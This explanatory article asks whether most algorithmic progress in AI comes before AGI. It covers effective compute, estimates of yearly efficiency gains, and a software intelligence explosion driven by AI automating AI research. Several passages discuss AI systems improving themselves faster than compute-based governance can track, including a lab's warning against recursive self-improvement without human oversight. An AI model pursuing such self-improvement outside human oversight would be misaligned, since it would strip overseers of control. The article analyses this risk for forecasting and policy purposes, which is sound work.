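# Does most algorithmic progress in AI happen before artificial general intelligence exists?

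## What is being asked, and why does it matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve for two broad reasons. Developers give them more computing power ("compute"), and researchers find ways to get more ability from each unit of compute, which is called algorithmic progress. The question is how much of that progress will happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, and how much will be left for AGI to find.

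The answer affects how abruptly AI could move from human level to far beyond it. An AI that can do all human cognitive work can also do AI research. If large algorithmic gains remain at that point, these AIs could make them quickly, on chips that companies already own. If people and weaker AI systems have made most of the gains by then, further progress will depend mainly on more and better chips, which require factories and take years to produce.

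### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Developers get more compute by spending more on chips or by waiting for hardware engineers to design better ones. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses two OpenAI language models to illustrate what compute alone can do. It describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly babbled, while GPT-3 could hold a coherent conversation and write working code.

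Algorithms, in the broad sense of this debate, are nearly everything else: the design of the neural network, the training procedure, the choice and cleaning of data, and techniques developers apply after the main training, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use a web browser. The research group Epoch AI calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because much of the gain may come from better data. Both Epoch AI and Forethought often write "software progress" instead.

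Some of these gains make an existing ability cheaper, and others produce an ability that earlier systems lacked. Forethought treats OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a saving in cost, whereas prompting a model to think step by step brought out reasoning that it did not otherwise show. The two kinds overlap, because a developer who can train a model with half the compute can use the saved compute to train a larger one, and larger models tend to do new things. This makes it tempting to measure all algorithmic progress with a single number.

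Effective compute is the compute used in training multiplied by how efficiently current algorithms use it, relative to a reference year. Suppose a company trains its next model with three times the compute of the last one, using algorithms that are four times as efficient. Reaching a given level of ability now takes a quarter of the compute it used to, so effective compute has risen by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12. A rival with the old algorithms would need twelve times the compute of the company's last model to match the new one.

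Researchers infer the factor of four by comparing models, because they can't measure it directly. Epoch AI points to gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Something other than training compute must explain the improvement. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency overall improves around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

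The simple multiplication also works only if an improvement gives the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one. Some improvements, called scale-dependent innovations, help more as training compute grows. No single figure such as "four times" describes them, because the same idea might save a little compute in a small experiment and a great deal at the frontier. This makes it hard to say how much of the gain comes from the idea and how much from the compute.

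### Reading the scale

Effective compute covers such a wide range that forecasters measure it in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, and six are a factor of one million, or about 20 doublings.

A logarithmic scale gives every order of magnitude the same amount of space. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 100,000 to one million, and the midpoint between 1 and one million is 1,000. Multiplying quantities means adding their distances on the scale, so tripling compute (about 0.48 orders of magnitude) and quadrupling efficiency (about 0.60) add up to about 1.08 orders of magnitude, or a factor of twelve.

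Anything that grows by a constant percentage, and so has a constant doubling time, appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. An upward bend means that the doubling time is shrinking. It is easy to forget how much the scale compresses growth. If each centimetre of the axis represents a tenfold increase, the last centimetre of a six-centimetre climb contains about nine times as much absolute growth as the first five combined.

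Tom Davidson's January 2023 model of AI progress, which the blog Astral Codex Ten explained for lay readers, ranks every AI system, present or future, by the effective compute needed to train it. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 is at about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. An earlier forecast, Biological Anchors, put the median requirement for human-level AI at 10<sup>35</sup>, eleven orders of magnitude higher. These figures are old and rough, but the approach is still used. Larger training runs can cover part of such a gap and better algorithms another part, so it makes sense to ask how far algorithms have come and how far they could still go.

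### When does AGI arrive?

Deciding what counts as "before AGI" requires a date or event that marks AGI's arrival, and people who use the term have different events in mind. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, not one that only scores well on narrow tests. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a very demanding test Hassabis has proposed, in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

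Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, describes AGI in levels rather than as a single threshold. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI can do everything human minds can, including exceptional achievements such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and artificial superintelligence goes beyond that. Legg would consider a system minimal AGI if it passed a comprehensive suite of ordinary human tasks and if teams of people with full access to it then searched for months without finding a weak point.

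OpenAI has defined AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. The disagreement became public in September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Legg thought this premature and did not think that Astra met even OpenAI's definition, according to a Chinese account of his interview with the *Financial Times*, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). DeepMind's standard is higher and requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

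The answer can depend heavily on how AGI is defined. Legg expects full AGI to follow minimal AGI by three to six years. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving at Epoch AI's central guess of tenfold a year, it would rise by a factor of 1,000 to 1 million in that interval. At twofold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would rise by a factor of 8 to 64. People who agree on the facts could still differ on whether all of that progress came before or after AGI, depending on whether they mean full or minimal AGI.

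Much of the writing on this question avoids the word AGI and asks when AI will be able to do AI research. Forethought calls such a system ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and defines it as AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. This is full automation of AI research, and it need not coincide with any of the definitions above. A system could be an excellent machine-learning researcher but a poor composer, or could do most people's desk work without being much use in frontier research. Full automation of AI research is probably the most useful marker for separating earlier gains from later ones, because it is the point at which AI can take over the search for better algorithms.

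### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability, or just below it, to far beyond it. Davidson measures most of this period by the share of all human jobs that AI can do, weighted by economic value. In the central scenario of Davidson's model, that share rises from 20% to 100% in about three years. Davidson's best guess is that going from AGI to superintelligence then takes 1 to 12 months. The whole takeoff is very fast in this forecast, even though each month's systems are only somewhat better than the previous month's.

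An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, is one cause of takeoff. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

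Good's argument establishes that the loop can start, but not how far or how fast it runs, since each new design might be only slightly better than the last and much harder to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later treated this as a problem of growth rates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking how much more intelligence a system gets by reinvesting the intelligence it has. People have disputed the speed of takeoff at least since 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it.

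The most relevant kind of explosion here is a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better algorithms while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. AI systems write better algorithms, which yield AI researchers that are smarter, or cheaper to run and so more numerous, and those researchers then write still better algorithms. Forethought holds hardware constant to see whether this loop could work without new chips. Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

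Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation that shows how past progress could affect the pace after AGI. It starts with the assumption that 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, the easy ideas are assumed to be gone, and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. If AGI took 10<sup>32</sup> operations to train over four months, and the company then uses a tenth of that hardware to run AI researchers that each need 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, it can run about 100 million of them. If the work divides neatly among them, they finish the next doubling in weeks.

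The calculation assumes that the research people did before AGI makes each doubling take a hundred times as much work. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If each doubling took ten thousand times as much work, the same 100 million AI researchers would need four years for one doubling. The calculation also leaves out the researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could slow them down considerably.

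### Two pictures of the same history

If, hypothetically, the best algorithms anyone could ever run in practice were a trillion times as efficient as those of some reference year, total algorithmic progress since that year would span twelve orders of magnitude.

In one scenario, AGI arrives after researchers have found ten of the twelve orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, and AI finds the last two. That hundredfold gain would match the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Astral Codex Ten, so algorithms would give AGI something like one more step of that size. After that, its abilities would grow only as fast as companies could add hardware.

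In the other case, AGI arrives after four orders of magnitude of progress, with eight still ahead. The remaining factor is 100 million, equal to four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and enormous numbers of AI researchers might make those jumps within months or a few years. Nobody knows whether the total is twelve orders of magnitude, and the true position could easily lie between the two cases. Still, most disagreements about the software intelligence explosion involve some view of how much progress is left and how hard it is to make.

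The answer matters to governments because, as Forethought points out, most proposals for governing AI work through hardware. They would track who owns chips, or require safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Even a hundredfold gain in efficiency lets a developer reach the same ability with 1% of the compute, well under a threshold that earlier models with that ability exceeded. A 100-million-fold gain would make the threshold meaningless, and if it came within months, safeguards designed for the first AGI would soon have to work on very different systems. Epoch AI also observes that if rivals can easily copy better algorithms, people with far less compute may soon be able to reproduce a dangerous ability from the frontier.

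AI companies now treat the feedback loop as a present concern. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as having begun to automate more of their own development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", given how uncertain the alignment of these systems remains. Outsiders have only a partial view of how far the process has gone. METR, an independent evaluator, could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

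## What would "most" mean, and how could it be counted?

Splitting twelve orders of magnitude of progress into ten before AGI and two after, or four before and eight after, already assumes a unit. One could instead measure progress by raw efficiency, separate inventions, hours of research, calendar years, or gains in AI systems' abilities. These measures differ enough that "most algorithmic progress happens before AGI" can be true in one unit and false in another, even among people who agree on every fact.

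### Absolute efficiency

Suppose the efficiency of algorithms is 1 in some reference year and 10 million when AGI arrives, and that one further tenfold gain remains before algorithms reach their effective limits, the best efficiency that any algorithm could reach in practice on given hardware. The final level is then 100 million, and 90 million of that, or 90%, comes after AGI. The share would be the same if efficiency at AGI were 1,000 or a trillion, so it doesn't depend on how much progress came before AGI.

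When progress is measured in absolute efficiency, most of it comes before AGI only if efficiency less than doubles afterward. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles in under eight months. This measure therefore puts most progress after AGI in nearly every scenario worth discussing, and it doesn't distinguish a small remaining gain from a huge one.

Counting in absolute terms also makes a past invention's contribution depend on when it came. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms for pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from text, had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as using about 22,000 times more compute. It attributed about a sevenfold gain to the transformer, the neural-network design that nearly all large language models have used since its introduction in 2017. If efficiency starts at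 1, a sevenfold gain adds 6 if it comes first in the sequence and almost 19,000 if it comes last. Measured in orders of magnitude, it makes up about 20% of the total wherever it comes.

### Orders of magnitude

Let B be the number of orders of magnitude gained between a chosen starting year and AGI. Let H be the algorithmic headroom, meaning the number still available when AGI arrives. Then:

share of progress before AGI = B / (B + H)

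Most progress comes before AGI if B is larger than H.

As an illustration, suppose the count starts in 2012, around the beginning of the deep-learning era, and AGI, in the sense of full automation of AI research, arrives in 2027. If efficiency triples every year, which is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, it grows by a factor of about 14 million over those fifteen years, and B is about 7.2. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a speculative range of 6 to 16 for H. The share before AGI is then 7.2 / 13.2, or 55%, if H is 6, and 7.2 / 23.2, or 31%, if H is 16.

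Progress may have been faster recently. If efficiency grew tenfold a year over the last five of the fifteen years, B rises to about 9.8 and the share ranges from 62% down to 38%.

Both ranges include 50%, but the example leans towards "less than half". If every value of H between 6 and 16 is equally likely, as Forethought's simulation assumes, B exceeds H in 12% of cases at the slower rate and 38% at the faster one. A somewhat larger B would reverse the result.

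### Inventions, effort and years

Progress could also be measured by counting inventions. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Only two of the 36 are older than the transformer, and 33 came after it. The catalogue covers only methods that those models used, so it leaves out older ideas that the field has dropped. The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate invention. Barnett lists two techniques, multi-token prediction and fill-in-the-middle training, twice each, because DeepSeek did its own later work on both.

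A bigger problem with counting inventions is that they differ enormously in size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the gains up to 2023 and attributed 72% of them, in orders of magnitude, to the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to transformers. That is far above the 20% in Ho and colleagues' model, partly because Gundlach and colleagues let the transformer's advantage grow with compute. Measuring the smaller inventions separately can also overstate their total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested separately, the gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate results. If AI researchers produced thousands of minor improvements after AGI, an invention count would put nearly all progress after AGI, even if those improvements together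 achieved less than the transformer did.

Counting research effort gives much the same answer as counting absolute efficiency, although effort is an input to progress and the question is about the output. Forethought measures the difficulty of research by r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At its median value of 1.2, a further tenfold gain in efficiency after AGI would raise cumulative effort almost sevenfold, so about 85% of all effort would come after AGI. That effort could also come quickly. Forethought assumes, for concreteness, that full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. A company could then do fifteen years of its former research labour in about six days. It would not make fifteen years of progress in that time, because experiments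 still need compute, and Forethought's median guess is that software progress would be only eight times as fast at first.

Calendar time has the opposite bias. If AGI arrives fifteen years after 2012 and AI finds all the remaining improvements in the next three years, 83% of the time falls before AGI. If finding them takes fifty years, the share is 23%. An abrupt explosion would therefore produce the highest share before AGI, even though the later gains matter most in that case.

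### Ability, and a claim about the transformer

People mostly care about what AI systems can do, but ability is hard to use as a unit of progress because it has no natural scale. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on this index in September 2026. Such scores are useful for ranking models, but nobody can say what fraction of all possible ability 166 represents. A test with a maximum score is even less suitable, because if AGI gets every question right, all the progress the test measures will come before AGI, however much AI improves afterwards.

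Forethought avoids this problem by assuming that each doubling of effective compute adds as much ability as it has in recent years. If so, the share of ability gained from algorithms before AGI equals the share of orders of magnitude gained from them before AGI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress is the same at every scale of compute, because there is too little data to test the alternative in detail. Orders of magnitude are therefore a good proxy for ability only if these assumptions hold.

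Confusion between these units probably explains a claim on AI forums that the vast majority of algorithmic progress, in percentage terms, came before the transformer, and that algorithms have supplied only about 5–15% of progress since 2018. The figures resemble a calculation by Ho and colleagues, who divided improvements in text prediction between algorithms and scale, averaging over the orders in which the two could be added. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, and 5–13% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to three later models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher.

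These are shares of *all* progress in each period, so they can fall even while algorithms improve at a steady pace. Suppose algorithms contribute one order of magnitude in each of two periods, while compute contributes 1.5 orders in the earlier period and 9 in the later one. The share from algorithms drops from 40% to 10%, although the algorithmic gain is the same. Something like this seems to have happened, since Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer and think faster growth in compute more likely explains the falling share. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Erdil and Besiroglu, reports a similar pattern in image recognition, with algorithms more important in early years and compute in later ones.

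The forum claim is true if it means that algorithms supplied a larger percentage of each period's performance gain before the transformer than after it, but false if algorithmic progress is counted in orders of magnitude. At a steady rate, only a little over a third of the algorithmic gains from 2012 to 2027 would have come before the transformer in mid-2017. The claim gives no reason to think that algorithmic improvements are nearly exhausted.

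### What moves the fraction

Even after the unit is settled, B depends on when the count starts. The table repeats the illustrative calculation for three starting years, with AGI in 2027 and H ranging from 6 to 16.

| Count starts in | Share before AGI, threefold a year throughout | Share before AGI, tenfold a year from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 76% to 54% | 78% to 58% |
| 2012 | 55% to 31% | 62% to 38% |
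| 2018 | 42% to 21% | 53% to 30% |

The 1987 row extends the threefold rate back to years that neither estimate used here covers. But it shows that with an early enough start, most progress comes before AGI for every value of H in the range, even though the assumptions about AGI and the future are the same in every row.

The share of progress that comes before AGI also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each input. The efficiency of this series rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Over fifteen years, the LSTM baseline would give a B of about 3.2 and the transformer baseline a B of 0.3. With H at 6, the share before AGI would be 35% using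 the LSTM baseline and 5% using the transformer baseline.

Moving the definition of AGI has an even stronger effect, because every order of magnitude added to B is subtracted from H. Take B as 7.2 and H as 11, the middle of Forethought's range, which puts 40% of progress before AGI. If that AGI is only minimal, and full AGI follows three to six years later, as Legg expects, the share before full AGI would be 56% to 73% with tenfold progress a year, or 47% to 55% with threefold. The remaining gains in Forethought's model also depend on the starting point. They range from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation of AI research, and from 9 to 19 in a version that starts from the AI of 2025.

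Better training data can be counted as algorithmic progress or left out, provided that both sides of the fraction follow the same rule. Ho and colleagues can't separate it from better algorithms, so their rate includes both. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, gives a sense of how much the choice could matter. It compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train. The post breaks this 600-fold saving down roughly into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the hardware, and eightfold from data. Excluding hardware, the saving is two orders of magnitude, or 1.1 if data is excluded too.

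Removing the same proportion for data from the main example would cut B from 7.2 to about 4 and the share before AGI to between 20% and 40%. But Forethought's estimate of H also includes large gains from better data, so it would be a mistake to exclude data from past progress and still count it in future progress. If data made up the same proportion of H, removing it from both B and H would leave the original share unchanged.

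A harder problem is that B and H measure different things. B comes from studies of how much less compute it takes to reach an old level of ability, while Forethought's H is about how much more ability the same compute could provide. Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, can achieve the first kind of gain without the second. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That is a reduction of 1.5 orders of magnitude, but it doesn't give the developer a system better than the teacher.

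The gap may be large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which studies models without extended reasoning, finds that the compute needed to reach modest ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000, or 3.9 orders of magnitude. Improvements shared across developers raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5, or 0.9 orders of magnitude. The larger figure also includes techniques specific to one developer or one model, so the mismatch explains at most part of the difference.

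There is no reliable way to convert between the two. *Appendix*, a post on how better algorithms translate into research labour, guesses that doubling what frontier compute can do is as hard as cutting the cost of running an existing ability by a factor of 2.38. If the same ratio held for training, the 7.2 orders of magnitude in the main example would be equivalent to about 5.8 at the frontier, and the share before AGI would be 49% to 27%. The post gives a very wide range around its guess, including values that would raise the share instead.

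### The unit that matters for an intelligence explosion

For a software intelligence explosion, orders of magnitude are the right unit, because the feedback loop depends on proportional gains. If an AI researcher takes half as much compute to run, a company can run twice as many on the same chips, whether efficiency has gone from 1 to 2 or from 1 million to 2 million. Gains should also be measured "upwards", as the increase in ability from a fixed amount of compute, because the loop runs on existing hardware. Running an old model with less compute helps only if that model is good enough to do the research.

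In Forethought's model, however, how far the loop accelerates progress depends on H and the starting value of r, not directly on B / (B + H). Progress accelerates while r is above 1, and r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the effective limits. If r starts at 1.2, acceleration stops after a sixth of the remaining distance, which is one order of magnitude if H is 6 and 2.7 if H is 16. Slower gains can continue beyond that point. B matters only indirectly, because past progress may have used up the easy improvements and lowered r by the time AI takes over the research.

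The same fraction can therefore correspond to very different gains after AGI. Half of all progress comes after AGI whether B and H are both 2 or both 7, but that half is a hundredfold gain in the first case and a ten-million-fold gain in the second. In the main example, the case most favourable to "most progress comes before AGI" combines faster recent progress with an H of 6. It puts 62% of progress before AGI, but still leaves a millionfold improvement to come afterwards.

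## How fast have algorithms improved so far?

Published estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, including the threefold and tenfold rates used in these calculations. No company retrains the same model every year to measure how much less compute it needs, so researchers infer the rate from models that companies released for other reasons. They either compare models of equal ability or fit a statistical model to many systems.

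### Comparing models of equal ability

Take two models that are equally good at something. If the earlier one took C<sub>1</sub> operations to train, the later one took C<sub>2</sub>, and T years separate them, then:

yearly gain = (C<sub>1</sub> / C<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/T</sup>

Nanochat matched GPT-2 about seven years later at roughly a hundredth of the cost, after accounting for cheaper hardware. If the compute needed fell by the same factor, the yearly gain is 100<sup>1/7</sup>, or about 1.9 times.

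Two models released close together can give a very different answer. Epoch AI gives the example of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month later, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. T is one-twelfth of a year, so the calculated yearly gain is 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. This is far too high because the calculation counts a difference between the two companies as a month of algorithmic progress.

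Errors in compute estimates distort the yearly gain less when the models compared are further apart in time. If a researcher's guess at the later model's compute is wrong by a factor of three, the yearly gain is also wrong by a factor of three when the models are one year apart, but only by a factor of 1.17 when they are seven years apart.

Few models have exactly the same ability, so most studies of this kind group models of similar ability, plot their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and fit a line. The slope gives the yearly rate of improvement. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. Many of the lines are fitted to only a handful of models, and one implied a 30,000-fold gain per year, so the median across many ability levels is more trustworthy than any single line.

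Researchers can also compare models that used equal compute but differ in ability, if they can convert the difference in ability into compute. For GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, the MMLU scores of other OpenAI models without extended reasoning give a rough estimate of how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. This implies a gain in algorithmic efficiency of twofold to fivefold a year, or about 32-fold to 3,100-fold over five years.

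### Fitting a statistical model

The statistical approach doesn't need matching models. It uses every system with a known release date, a measure of ability and an estimate of training compute, and in its simplest form assumes that:

ability = a × log<sub>10</sub>(compute) + b × date + constant

Here a is the ability gained from ten times as much compute at a given date, and b is the ability gained in a year at a given level of compute. Dividing b by a gives the number of orders of magnitude of extra compute that would have had the same effect as one year of better algorithms, so:

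yearly gain = 10<sup>b/a</sup>

Figures from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, show how this works. On the ability scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models gained 0.30 units a year from better software and 0.27 from more compute. Tadepalli elsewhere takes frontier training compute to have grown 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude. If that growth produced the 0.27 units, a is 0.27 / 0.65, or about 0.41. Then b/a is 0.30 / 0.41, or 0.73 orders of magnitude, which is a yearly gain of about 5.3-fold. This approximate reconstruction is close to the paper's own result of sixfold.

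Using more data means making stronger assumptions. The simple equation requires ability to rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, and efficiency to grow at a constant rate. It also implies that every company has equally good algorithms on any given date.

### The main estimates

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a more elaborate model of this kind to 231 systems from 2012 to 2023, measuring ability by how well each system predicted text. Tadepalli reports their result that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a yearly gain of 2<sup>12/8.4</sup>, or 2.7-fold, which people usually round to three. The interval corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with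 updated data gave the same central estimate but a much wider interval, 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

The threefold estimate is still the most familiar in this literature, but it is best treated as historical. The study behind it excludes improvements made after pre-training, and its data end in 2023, before companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

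A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with their capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The analysis kept only the models that had used less compute than any earlier model to reach or exceed a given score, and fitted a line through them. It includes some gains from post-training and gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI lists the median as 16-fold and Scher's overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

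One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 drive the results. Both are reputed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When an inefficient model is the first to reach some level of ability, the next company to reach it will probably use far less compute, even if nobody has invented anything in the meantime. The commenter expected the same method to give results close to those of earlier work if these models were excluded.

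This seems a good reason not to use 60-fold as the rate at which the best algorithms improve. It could still be about right for how fast the cost of copying a new ability falls after someone first demonstrates it, which might matter more to a regulator worried about a dangerous ability spreading. But the rate at which the best algorithms improve is more relevant to the share of algorithmic progress that comes before AGI.

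*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in the same month, puts models evaluated on different tests on one scale of ability. Its main statistical analysis finds that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about 6-fold a year, with 95% intervals that range from 2-fold to 50-fold across families of models. Ordinary least-squares regression instead gives 20-fold (95% interval 7-fold to 40-fold). Directly comparing models of similar ability gives a central estimate of 10-fold, but individual comparisons range from 2-fold to 400-fold. The three methods' estimates differ by a factor of more than three, even though the same team applied them to much the same data.

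In a 2025 paper, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use another measure of ability, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. They assume that time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of effective compute, and they split that growth between compute and algorithms. Epoch AI lists the resulting rate of algorithmic progress as threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 40-fold. The growth rate that Tadepalli quotes from the same paper is equivalent to 3.6-fold a year.

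| Estimate | Data | Approach | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, updated data) |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Lines through the most efficient models | 16× median, 20× overall guess | 2× to 200× (80%, for the overall guess) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Common ability scale | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
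| Same paper | Same scale | Ordinary least squares | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same paper | Same scale | Direct comparison | 10× | 2× to 400× (range of comparisons) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizons | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Epoch AI | Literature as a whole | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The last row is the guess used earlier for overall progress. Unlike the studies above it, it is meant to cover all training, including everything after pre-training. It comes from an opinion piece whose author, who also co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, jokes about how easily the number might change. It is a reasonable summary of a messy literature, but it is not a measurement.

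### Slower rates from other evidence

Several other lines of evidence suggest rates closer to twofold or threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* found that the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months). That is a 2.5-fold gain a year, with an interval of 1.4-fold to 8-fold.

Researchers can also retrain old and new designs, which lets them control what changes. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with language models account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of publicly available methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The gains they attribute to data and to model design multiply to about 44-fold over the six years,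 or 1.9-fold a year.

These experiments don't require guessing what a company did, but they are tiny compared with frontier training runs. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> and extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup>, a factor of 100,000. Small runs are a poor guide to innovations whose benefits depend on scale, and experiments with public methods also miss any methods that companies have kept secret.

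The cost of running models provides another check on the rate of algorithmic progress. Tadepalli cites a team led by Gundlach that measured the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with models that anyone can download. After adjusting for hardware, whose performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, the team estimated an algorithmic gain of 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. Raw prices for a fixed ability have fallen far faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. Much of that drop has little to do with better algorithms in the sense used here. For instance, companies cut their prices and use extra compute to train small models that are cheap to run.

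Tadepalli averages four of these lower estimates, giving half the weight to the one based on prices, and gets 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's guess is four times as high. Post-training may explain much of the difference, since most of the evidence for the lower estimates comes from pre-training or image recognition.

### Why the estimates disagree

The most basic problem is that companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. Outsiders have to estimate it from clues and leave out any model they can't estimate it for. Good measures of ability are scarce too, because models soon get nearly everything right on a test and it stops being useful for comparison. The resulting datasets are small enough that one or two odd models can change the answer.

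Differences between companies can bias a statistical model in either direction. If the companies with the most compute also have the best algorithms, an analysis that assumes everyone has the same algorithms will attribute their whole advantage to compute. That makes the estimate of a too large and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too low. If companies with poor algorithms spend heavily on compute, the error goes the other way. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, that allowing for such differences could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. A ninefold reduction would turn a sixfold yearly gain into a gain of only 22%.

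Post-training is probably the largest gap in the evidence. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and companies publish very little about how much compute this takes. Kaplan gives examples of how much models can improve at this stage, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists in a table. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but on Anthropic's capability index GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 137. A study that measured ability by pre-training loss would find almost no progress between GPT-4o and o1.

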